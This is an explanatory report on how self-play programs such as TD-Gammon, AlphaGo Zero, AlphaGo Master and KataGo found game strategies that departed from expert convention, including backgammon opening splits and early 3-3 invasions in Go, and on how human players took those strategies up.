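# Game strategies that programs found by self-play, and how human players took them up

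## How a program can learn a game from its own play

In self-play, a game program generates its own training data by playing against itself. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached master level this way in the early 1990s. In 2016 and 2017, the company DeepMind used self-play, with and without human data, to build programs that beat the strongest human Go players and a champion chess program. These programs settled on some moves that human experts had rejected or never tried, and human players have since adopted a number of them.

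Programs differ in how much their training relied on human games. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero.

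### The two games

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour form a string that shares its liberties. When enemy stones fill a string's last liberty, the whole string is removed from the board, as the British Go Association explains in *How to Play*. The aim is to win territory, according to *How to Play Go* by the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's professional association. Under the area scoring that most programs use, players earn one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround at the end. White, who moves second, receives extra points called komi, set at 7.5 in AlphaGo Zero's matches.

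Go games usually open in the corners, because two edges of the board already enclose part of the area there. A group of stones is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty points, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. According to one answer in the Stack Exchange thread *why do player start with fighting for the corners in go*, the smallest such group takes six stones in a corner and ten in the middle of the board.

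Go players have studied corner fights for centuries and developed many joseki, sequences they accept as fair to both sides. They judge fairness by experience and analysis, not proof, so they can be wrong. Many joseki begin from a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from both edges. The stone claims a large corner but leaves room inside it for an opponent to play on the point three lines from both edges, a move called a 3-3 invasion.

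Opening theory in chess is the accumulated analysis of the game's first moves. Its main lines have names, such as the Ruy Lopez, in which both sides advance the king's pawn two squares, each brings out a knight, and White then attacks Black's knight with a bishop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found twelve openings that each appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. Traditional chess programs look up their first moves in a stored book of such openings, but AlphaZero had no book.

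### Policy prior, value estimate and tree search

AlphaGo Zero relies on a single neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable weights. Its input is the current position, the seven positions before it, and the colour to move. It has two outputs. The policy prior is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, which ranks the moves before the program looks ahead. The value estimate, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win. A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.5 means the player to move has a 75% chance of winning. In chess, where draws are common, AlphaZero's value estimate is the expected result, with a draw counted as 0.

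A network can also learn a human-data prior, which is a policy prior learned from human games. Silver and colleagues trained such a network to compare it with AlphaGo Zero. It had the same architecture and learned from amateur games on the KGS Go server, with the human player's move as the only right answer.

Looking ahead is the job of tree search, here Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the root, the program builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation walks down the tree and at every position takes the move with the highest value of

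Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

In this rule, s is the position and a is a candidate move. Q(s, a) is the average value estimate from earlier simulations that went through that move. P(s, a) is the move's policy prior, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of exploration.

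When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program attaches the priors to the new position's moves and carries the value estimate back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its Q. Because the players take turns, the estimate counts in favor of the move at one level and against the move at the next.

The second term of the rule is an exploration bonus, which is large for a move with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as the visits accumulate. The prior therefore has the most influence on the early simulations, and Q gradually becomes more important. After the simulations, AlphaGo Zero chooses its move by visit count. This count reflects both the prior and Q, and separating their effects takes experiments like those described near the end of the report.

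### The training loop

The loop begins with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. It then runs as follows, with the settings Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo Zero.

1. From the current position the program runs 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds of work, and converts the visit counts into search probabilities.
2. It plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied, and after that it takes the most visited move.
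3. It goes on searching and moving for both sides until both pass, one resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules of Go determine the winner, and the program stores every position together with its search probabilities and the final result.
4. The network trains on positions sampled from the latest 500,000 games. Training moves the policy prior towards the search probabilities and the value estimate towards the result.
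5. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games, and the loop starts again.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. AlphaZero dropped the qualifying match between new and old networks, always used the latest network, and used only 800 simulations per move.

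The fourth step minimises a loss function, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from their targets. For one position it is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the value estimate. The sum runs over all moves a, where π(a) is the search probability of the move and p(a) is the network's policy prior for it. The symbol θ stands for all the weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The small constant λ, set to 0.0001, discourages large weights and so limits overfitting. (Silver and colleagues write it as c, which would clash with the exploration constant.)

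The program can improve through self-play because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network's policy prior alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts with better priors and value estimates. The loss does not use human moves. The designers supplied the rules, the scoring, a network structured to match the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its meaning.

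### KataGo and the Elo scale

Much of the later evidence about Go comes from KataGo, an open-source program on the same plan that David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street. In Wu (2019), *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, whereas DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go had used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for several days. KataGo's network also predicts the final margin in points and which player will own each intersection. Wu reasoned that errors in predicting ownership show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not. Predicting the margin also makes KataGo useful for judging human play, because it can measure a mistake in points as well as in winning chances.

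Whether KataGo learned without human games depends on the version. Wu's 2019 run used none. In the 2020 run, according to the developers' published training history, the first 117 days used no outside data and the last 40 experimented with some. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that between 5% and 10% of the material came from human games and other external sources, which supplied starting positions or "hint" moves that the search had to examine. The program still played out every game against itself. Volunteers have contributed since November 2020 to a public run that continues from the end of the 2020 run, so the network it started from had probably been trained on some outside positions too. The public run has used transformer networks since August 2026, and by late that year the KataGo training site listed more than 106 million training games.

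Developers compare versions of such programs by Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, which is about 75% for a lead of 200 points and ten wins for every loss for a lead of 400. These ratings can be misleading when a program has played only other versions of itself. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. KataGo's developers also warn that a rating gap measured between versions of their program may not carry over exactly to other opponents.

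### How a disfavoured move enters play

A loop in which the network imitates a search that it has guided could easily get stuck. Suppose that a good move has a prior of 0.0001, or 0.01%. This is realistic, since the notes on methods by KataGo's developers show three positions in which an older network gave the correct move priors of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. After 1,600 simulations, √N(s) is 40, and if the search has not yet visited the move, its bonus is 40 × 0.0001 / 1 = 0.004c. A favourite with a prior of 0.5 and 1,000 visits still has a bonus of about 0.02c. The search therefore passes over the good move unless that move starts with a better Q.

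Wu points out that if all moves had the same value, the selection rule would distribute visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The neglected move's share of 1,600 simulations would then be 0.16 of a visit. If it gets no visits, its search probability is zero, and training lowers its prior further.

AlphaGo Zero's remedy is random noise. Before each self-play search it replaces the priors at the root, and only there, with

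P = 0.75p + 0.25η

where p is the network's own prior and η is the move's share of a random split of 1 among the legal moves. The split comes from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that a few moves get a sizeable share and most get next to nothing. If the neglected move happens to draw a share of 0.2, its prior becomes 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05. Its bonus after 1,600 simulations without a visit would be about 2c. With c near 1 (Wu used 1.1) that outweighs practically any difference in Q, so the search tries the move, and in fact does so long before the 1,600th simulation.

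A 0.2 share of the noise is unusually large for one move. KataGo's developers roughly estimate that the noise selects about ten moves per search and gives each a prior of around 2.5%, so any one move on an empty board has about a 3% chance of being selected. KataGo directs half of the noise towards moves whose priors are tiny but still higher than those of most legal moves, because overlooked good moves tend to have such priors. The developers have not confirmed in controlled runs that this helps.

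If the network assigns a high value to the position after the move, Q is high and the search runs more simulations through that move. Suppose the move receives 400 of the 1,600 visits, which gives it a search probability of 0.25. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for a move is p(a) − π(a), here 0.0001 − 0.25, so training strongly raises the score. After enough such examples, the prior is high enough for the search to find the move without noise. If the games that contain the move end in wins, the value estimates of the resulting positions also rise.

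The first estimate may also be wrong. Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move could look bad on its first visit and never get a second. KataGo therefore guarantees a noised move at least √(2 × P × N(s)) visits, about 13 with the numbers above, and afterwards removes the forced visits from the training target unless the search found the move to be good. According to KataGo's developers, though, if the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the training data fill up with games that confirm the low value, and the prior falls towards zero. Noise helps but does not fully prevent this.

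Discovery by self-play can be slow, as an experiment in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* shows. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of 1713, is reputed to be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and the usual programs missed many of its key moves. Wu trained KataGo for a week, starting about 70% of the games from the problem or from variations in human solutions. The training did not indicate which moves the human analysts thought best. KataGo found the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves that changed the result from a three-point win for Black to a win for White by one or two points. Early human analysis tended to support these moves.

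### Four meanings of "outside human priors"

People who call a program's move "outside human priors" may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The program trained without human games. This is a fact about the training data and covers every move the program makes, however ordinary. AlphaGo Zero, for example, arrived by itself at several joseki that professionals already played.
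- The move is absent from human records. The answer depends on the database and on what counts as the same move. After a few dozen moves most Go games reach a position that nobody has recorded, so novelty late in a game is cheap.
- A model of human play gives the move a low probability. A suitable model is the human-trained network that KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists under July 2024, which predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods. A move may be improbable for a professional of one decade and routine in the next. The 0.0001 in the worked example is a different quantity, since it came from the program's own policy prior.
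- Experts judged the move to be bad. The evidence here is what strong players wrote, taught and said in commentaries. Beginners may play such a move every day, in which case it is common in the records and still has a poor reputation.

The guzumi move shows how much these meanings can differ. Human analysts had found it and thought it correct, yet a program strong enough to beat any of them took most of a week to reach it. The following sections specify which meaning applies in each case.

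## TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

The earliest well-documented case is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It chose its moves using a value estimate learned from its own games, with very little search and no policy prior. Within a few years, many top players had changed how they played three of the fifteen possible opening rolls.

Backgammon is a dice race in which two players move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the far end wins. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the beginning. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent, so players try to build several such points in a row. A player who wins before the opponent has taken off any checkers scores a gammon, worth double the stake. Players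 can also offer to double the stake during the game.

Each player numbers the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction of travel. The notation 24/23 means a move from the 24-point to the 23-point. At the start, each player has two checkers on the 24-point, five on the 13-point, three on the 8-point and five on the 6-point.

### Learning from the next position

In temporal-difference learning, a program moves its estimate for one position towards its estimate for the next. Suppose the program gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 60% after the next move. If it stored a separate number for every position, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the first estimate by a tenth of the difference, from 50% to 51%.

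Earlier positions in the game are also corrected, by an amount that shrinks by a constant factor λ with each step back. With λ = 0.7, if the estimate for the current position rises by 0.01, the estimate for the position one move earlier rises by 0.007 and the one before that by 0.0049. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back from the final positions to the opening.

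Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store, so TD-Gammon computes its estimates with a neural network. The learning rule changes the network's weights w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate for position t, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all positions k from the first to the current one. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how the estimate for position k responds to a small change in each weight. Since all positions share the same weights, correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for similar positions.

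*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network with four outputs, which estimate the chances of a normal win and a gammon for each side. Together they give the equity, the number of points a player would win or lose on average. In training, the network scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best score for the side to play. It started from random weights, and the first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal human play.

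### Self-play compared with expert choices

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from human play. It trained on 400 games that Tesauro played against himself, with his move as the right answer in each position, and it won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Its input included the number of checkers on each point and hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that the opponent would hit a blot.

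In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro compared networks that learned from self-play with networks trained on a database of more than 15,000 positions with expert choices. He gave both kinds only the raw board, without extra features. Each network played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human experts would beat about 75% of the time. The best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games, and the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. In another 10,000 games between these two, the self-taught network won 55%. It also won 50% of its games against Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had the extra features.

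The two methods used very different amounts of data, so the experiment cannot show that self-play positions are more instructive than expert ones. But a program can generate self-play positions in almost unlimited numbers. The best self-taught network trained on 200,000 games, or roughly ten million positions.

The networks trained on expert choices favoured blocking, as human experts did, while the self-taught networks ran and attacked more. Blocking often led the expert-trained networks into back games, which they evaluated badly. In a back game, a player who has fallen far behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit. Tesauro suggested that a program that imitates experts may reach situations it cannot handle, while a self-taught program at least learns to handle the situations its own strategy produces. But a self-taught program gets less practice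 in other situations, and this later became an issue in the debate about the opening.

Adding Neurogammon's features to the input made the self-taught network much stronger. With 80 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) and more than 300,000 training games, it won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions used these features, so although the programs learned without human games, their input contained concepts that human experts had developed.

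| Version | Input | Training games | Look-ahead | Result against leading players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early network | Raw board | 200,000 | 1 ply | Not played |
| 1.0 | Board and features | About 300,000 | 1 ply | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | Board and features | Well over 300,000 | 2 ply | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | Board and features | 1.5 million | 2 ply | Lost 1 point in 40 games |

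At one ply, the program scores only the positions it can reach with its current move. At two ply, its search also includes the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

The opponents included several former world champions. In the 40-game session, Bill Robertie trailed the program until the last game, when he overtook it. The samples are small, and dice luck can easily shift a 40-game total by nine points or more. Expert opinion of the individual moves adds useful evidence. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and told Tesauro that its positional judgment was "far better than mine". Woolsey still claimed an advantage in some technical positions where a human could calculate the answer.

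### Slotting and splitting

The opening changed for the rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. With each, players usually use the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13-point to help build a blockade. They then have to decide how to play the 1.

- Slotting means playing 6/5, which leaves a blot on the 5-point. This is the most valuable point to build early in the game, and a second checker there on the next turn would secure it.
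- Splitting means playing 24/23, which separates the two checkers at the back. It slightly improves their chances of escaping or forming a safe point, at little risk.

Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, gives the odds for slotting with a 2-1. The opponent can hit the blot with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and a hit sets the player back 20 steps in the race. If the opponent misses, 28 of the 36 rolls let the player cover the blot and make the point.

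According to Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006), players had split with a 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s. Then a new generation, many of them chess players, developed a "pure" style based on building blockades quickly, and won with it. By the end of the 1970s, a player could go through a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with these rolls. TD-Gammon's preferred move, splitting, was therefore well represented in human records. Of the four meanings of "outside human priors", only expert disapproval fits, and experts had disapproved of the move for a few decades at most.

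TD-Gammon gave the split a higher value with all three rolls. In 1992 Robertie published an article about the program in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, including the program's rollout analysis of the opening. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Robertie's short book *Learning from the Machine* (1993) is about his games against TD-Gammon.

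A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. Tesauro wrote that by 1995 slotting had "virtually disappeared from tournament competition". It remained more common online. Keith sampled about 2,500 openings for each roll from games played on an internet server between 1994 and 2004, mostly by advanced players and experts. With a 4-1, players split 74.5% of the time and slotted 20.3% of the time. With a 2-1, they split 60.1% of the time and slotted 35.6% of the time.

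### Doubts about the rollouts

Some leading players had a specific reason to hesitate before trusting TD-Gammon's rollouts on slotting. When a slotted blot is hit, the player often ends up in a back game, which the programs of the time played badly. If TD-Gammon lost back games that a good player would have won, its rollouts would make slotting look worse than it was. A rollout could not correct this error, because the same program played both sides.

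Woolsey (1995), in *Opening Rolls*, raised this problem when a reader asked about Tesauro's article. He also noted that the rollouts ignored the option to double the stake and that luck could affect even large samples. From the results of TD-Gammon and two other programs, he concluded, more cautiously than Tesauro, that the split was clearly better with a 4-1 and a little better with a 5-1, but that the two plays seemed about equal with a 2-1.

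Robertie reports that as later programs got better at playing back games, the value of slotting rose for all three rolls. With a 2-1 the slot became the preferred play again, so the sceptics had been partly right. The split kept a slight edge with a 5-1 and remained the right move with a 4-1. The Gammon Press, Robertie's publisher, reports that the later program eXtreme Gammon also slots with a 2-1 and that rollouts support the choice.

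The margins are very small. In Keith's rollouts with GNU Backgammon, another later program, the slot was ahead by 0.0043 points per game with a 2-1, and the split was ahead by 0.0087 with a 4-1. By comparison, a 3-1, the best opening roll, is worth 0.167 points. eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 4 away* lists the slot with a 2-1 as better by 0.0087 when the players need four and five points to win a match. Robertie said slotting with a 4-1 was wrong "by a substantial margin", which is hard to reconcile with Keith's figure.

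Early rollouts of a few thousand games could not have measured such gaps reliably. In Keith's figures, about 28% of games end in a gammon or backgammon, so the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. After 10,000 games for each play, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.02 points. Detecting a gap of 0.0043 points would take roughly a million games for each play, unless the program corrected for lucky rolls.

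The better play can also depend on how much a gammon counts. With a 4-1, the slot wins slightly more games than the split in Keith's rollouts (50.00% against 49.84%), but it also loses more gammons (14.5% of games against 13.5%). The split is therefore better when gammons count double, while the slot is better at a match score where losing a gammon is no worse than losing a single game.

Players eventually learned from the comparison why certain moves were better, as well as which to copy. Robertie explains the differences between the three rolls by where the other checker lands. After a 4-1 it lands on the 9-point, where 30 of the 36 possible next rolls make a good blocking point, so the player has little reason to take a risk. After a 2-1 it lands on the 11-point, where it adds only a couple of useful rolls, so the slot is worth the risk. Robertie's general rule is to take fewer risks when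 more of the next rolls will improve the position anyway.

A larger disagreement arose over a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4, which gave him four moves of four steps. He used two to hit a blot and two to strengthen his blockade with 11/7, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon also hit, but used the other two moves to advance two back checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. Under traditional theory this was wrong, because the 21-point was the better defensive position. Tesauro reports that a long rollout put the program's move ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, about ten times the gaps in the opening, and that most experts accepted the result. This rollout too depended on TD-Gammon's own play.

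### A value estimate with little search

At one ply, TD-Gammon chose between the slot and the split by comparing its value estimates for the positions after each move. It scored every legal move, so a good move could not go unexamined because of a low prior probability, as can happen in AlphaGo Zero. The dice also provided randomness, which AlphaGo Zero gets by adding noise to its search. Tesauro thought the dice helped the program discover new strategies by leading it to a wider range of positions.

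Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also considered the opponent's next move, which still covered only a small part of a typical game. *Programming Backgammon Using Self-Teaching Neural Nets* (2002) reports that the program's positional judgement rivals that of human experts without any look-ahead, and that it plays better than the best humans with a shallow search. TD-Gammon's estimate of a position was strong enough by itself to challenge a convention, but players changed their openings only after they had seen rollouts and tournament results.

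TD-Gammon's estimates for individual positions were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, far more than the difference between slotting and splitting. Tesauro explained that the positions being compared for a single move look very similar, so the network makes nearly the same error in each and still ranks them correctly. The errors are less likely to cancel out between the slot and the split, because the two plays lead to different kinds of games. A network that undervalues back games will underrate the slot more than the split. Looking one move further ahead would not remove the error, since a back game takes many more moves to play out.

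## Go corner sequences learned with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero and an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, learned Go with the same self-play algorithm, but Master started from human games and Zero started from random moves. Both came to play joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use, as well as moves that textbooks advised against. The two programs also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot fully show what the human games contributed. Programs that other developers later trained without human games provide further evidence about which openings self-play tends to produce.

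In many Go corner sequences, one player takes territory in the corner and in exchange the other gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Go players call the wall's effect on the surrounding area "influence". Influence is hard to value because it depends on later play elsewhere on the board, and several of the disagreements between programs and textbooks are about how much territory it is worth.

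### AlphaGo Zero's 72-hour run

Silver and colleagues published sample games from three stages of AlphaGo Zero's first run. After 3 hours, the program mostly tried to capture stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it showed a basic grasp of keeping groups alive and of territory and influence. A game from hour 70, which White won by half a point, contained several battles and a complicated ko fight. (In a ko, the players could capture and recapture the same stone forever, so the rules make a player wait a turn before retaking.) After 36 hours, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

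Silver and colleagues also looked for five joseki that are common in professional play: the small avalanche, the attach and draw back, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press and the pincer 3-3 point. All five appeared during the run. The shortest has six moves. With hundreds of legal moves at each turn, random play would almost never produce six particular moves in a row, so the program must have learned to favour at least some of them by the time the sequences appeared.

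The timeline marks the first time each joseki occurred, so a single occurrence was enough. Charts of the five joseki's frequency have vertical axes that end at values between 0.000025 and 0.004, so at least one joseki stayed very rare throughout the run.

A second timeline shows the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero favoured at different times. Each was the most frequent in at least one iteration, a batch of 25,000 games. The run's 4.9 million games make up about 196 iterations, averaging 22 minutes each, so a sequence could qualify by leading for only that long.

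At 10 hours of training, the program's favourite corner move was a weak one. It was probably a play on the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board, because one of the charts has that label and the others are labelled with more normal moves. At 47 hours, the program played the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence, with a continuation that is also common in professional games. It later found and came to prefer a continuation that human players had not known.

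### What it means to discard a joseki

The charts measure only how often each sequence occurred in AlphaGo Zero's training games, so a human joseki that the program learned and then "discarded" is one it played less often than before. The axes for the favoured sequences end at 0.035 or lower, so even the most popular one was a small part of the program's corner play, and a modest change in frequency could move another sequence into first place.

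A sequence can become rarer even if the program rates its final position as highly as before. Either side may find a slightly better move at some point in the sequence, or the starting position may come up less often. A program that places fewer stones on the 4-4 points, for example, will have fewer chances to invade under them.

A bad sequence can also survive in the training games. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) shows this for Leela Zero, an open-source program that copied AlphaGo Zero's method and used volunteers' computing power. The analysis covers about 110 successive versions, with up to 1,000 games from each. One corner pattern was somewhat popular in early versions and then disappeared. Another, an invasion on the 1-1 point under an opponent's 4-4 stone, still appeared about once in 250,000 patterns in fairly recent versions.

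The likely reason is the randomness in the early moves of training games. In the forum thread *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, Garf pointed out that the outermost line has more points than any other, so nearly random moves often land there. Garf added that the 1-1 invasion occurred in training games but not in matches between versions. Match games, or the program's value estimate after the sequence, are therefore better evidence than training games of which sequences the program evaluates as good.

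The absence of a move from the published games is also hard to interpret. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* discusses the double approach, in which a player puts stones on both sides of an opponent's 4-4 stone. Human players often answered by wedging a stone in between, and the oldest recorded example is from 1881. AlphaGo Zero never played the wedge in its published games. A small sample of finished games cannot show whether it tried the move during training and dropped it, or never considered it.

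### Ladders

Ladders are among the first tactics human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in training than other tactics, which surprised Silver and colleagues. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a string of stones and the other keeps extending it by one stone, so the two zigzag diagonally across the board. If the string reaches the edge, the attacker captures it. If it first runs into a stone of its own color, even one on the far side of the board, it usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a badly damaged position.

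Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied ladders more closely in *ELF OpenGo*. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. It started from random weights and played about 20 million games against itself in 16 days. The researchers tested successive versions of the network on 100 ladder positions. Its performance generally improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, got worse after each cut in the rate, and then recovered. Even late in training, the program made mistakes. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

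Reading a ladder means following a long, predictable line of play. Human Go players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead (Facebook AI, 2019). Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's structure is poorly suited to ladders. Its layers combine information from neighbouring points, so it may memorise particular ladders instead of learning a general rule. They did not test this explanation. An earlier prototype of ELF OpenGo also had trouble with ladders, yet it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly in these games, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

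### Agreement with professional moves

Silver and colleagues measured how close AlphaGo Zero's play was to human play by comparing it with their human-trained network. They gave each network positions from professional games and counted how often the move with the highest policy prior, without any search, was the one the professional had played. They also measured how well each network's value estimate predicted the winner. In the table, "blocks" are groups of layers in the network.

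| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human amateur games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's, but when it played using search, it lost to AlphaGo Zero within the first 24 hours of AlphaGo Zero's training. Silver and colleagues wrote that this suggests AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

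The self-taught networks' play also overlapped a lot with human play. A network trained to copy people matched professionals in only 54.3% of positions, partly because professionals would often choose different moves from one another. The smaller self-taught network matched them about nine-tenths as often, without having seen a human game. The larger one was much stronger and matched them slightly more often, so agreement clearly did not just fall as the program became stronger. The larger network also trained for longer, so either its size or the extra training could have raised its agreement.

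ELF OpenGo showed a similar pattern. Less than a tenth of the way through training, it matched about 46% of moves from 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015, and the rate then stayed there. The program kept improving for most of the run, so its later gains probably did not come from predicting professionals better.

Overall agreement is a limited measure of joseki because it counts every move equally. Many positions have one obvious move, such as saving a large group that is about to die, and any strong player will find it. Tian and colleagues found that agreement settled at different levels in different stages of the game, which they explained by early positions being more ambiguous. A program could change all its favourite openings and still match professionals on most of the remaining moves.

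Silver and colleagues write in their preprint that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but in their table its error is the highest of the three. A network that rated every position as even would have an error of 0.25. The table is more likely to be right than the sentence, which would be correct if it were about predicting moves.

Human games may still be good material for learning to judge positions, despite the human-trained network's poor result. Silver and colleagues gave game results only a hundredth of their normal weight in its training, to stop it from memorising who had won each game. It also learned from amateur games, in which a lead is less secure because the players make more mistakes. Its error on amateur games new to it was 0.185, close to the self-taught networks' error on professional games.

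### AlphaGo Master's new moves

In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Like the other versions before AlphaGo Zero, it first trained on human games (DeepMind, 2017). It then improved through self-play with the same learning algorithm, network architecture and tree search as Zero. Like TD-Gammon, it used hand-made input features, which it kept from the older AlphaGo. It also kept the older program's rollouts, here meaning quick playouts within the search whose results count alongside the value estimate.

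DeepMind's 2017 article *Innovations of AlphaGo* reports that the program usually played modern joseki, and also describes some moves that most players would have rejected.

The best-known sequence is the early 3-3 invasion. The textbook version secures the corner immediately but gives the defender a strong wall. Go books described this as a bad trade in the opening, when the board is mostly empty and the wall can affect a large part of it. Master invaded early but left out some of the textbook exchanges, pairs of moves in which the invader makes the corner safer and the defender makes the wall stronger. This left the corner slightly less secure, but the invader could still escape along the side or finish the textbook sequence later, and the defender could not prevent both. Master got the territory and gave the defender only moderate influence.

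Human players had often invaded at the 3-3 point, but usually later in the game. Of the four meanings of "outside human priors", expert disapproval therefore fits the early invasion best, and what experts disapproved of was the timing. Leaving out the exchanges was the newer idea. According to 361points, the early invasion is the biggest blind spot in human Go, and the wedge against the double approach may be the second biggest.

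The "Magic Sword" is a notoriously complex family of joseki, named after the cursed sword of the Japanese swordsmith Muramasa. In the usual result, one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. As White, Master often gave up its access to the outside in return for territory, which left Black with a powerful wall. Most players would not have considered this because the wall looked too valuable. Master then approached the wall, and Black had to either spend a move reinforcing what was supposed to be an asset or let White attack it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's leading professionals, played the variation in a tournament game and won.

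In another game, Master placed six stones in a row along the second line. According to a Go saying, the fourth line brings influence, the third line brings territory and the second line brings only defeat. A stone on the second line has only one row of points beneath it, so each move gains little while the opponent builds a wall above. Master's six stones gained about four points of territory on the side. They also kept two groups of White stones apart, and Master then reduced White's influence from above and below until Master was winning.

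DeepMind selected these examples as highlights before a public event, so they cannot show how often Master departed from convention. DeepMind's explanations of the moves are also human interpretations, since the program produces only move probabilities and estimates of who will win. But the examples show that a program that starts from human games can still find moves that human experts had rejected.

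This is easier to explain for the 3-3 invasion than for a move that nobody plays. People often played the invasion later in the game, so a prior learned from human games would probably give it some probability in the opening too, and the search could try it without much help from random noise.

In December 2017, DeepMind released a teaching tool that gives AlphaGo Master's estimates of the winning chances for many opening moves. Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game* reports that the tool covers 6,000 opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and 75 games between AlphaGo and human players. Because the tool starts from openings that people played, it is a better guide to how Master judged human choices than to what Master would have played by itself.

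### AlphaGo Zero against Master

After its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, with two hours of thinking time per player. In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master 4,858. With that difference, Zero would be expected to win about 87% of games, close to the 89% it won in the match.

The score does not show that starting from human games made Master weaker. Master also had the hand-made features and the rollouts, and any of these differences could have affected the result. Silver and colleagues do not give Master's training time in their description of it, so Zero may have trained for longer. The features did not necessarily make Master weaker, since Wu found that some game-specific inputs still helped KataGo learn considerably faster.

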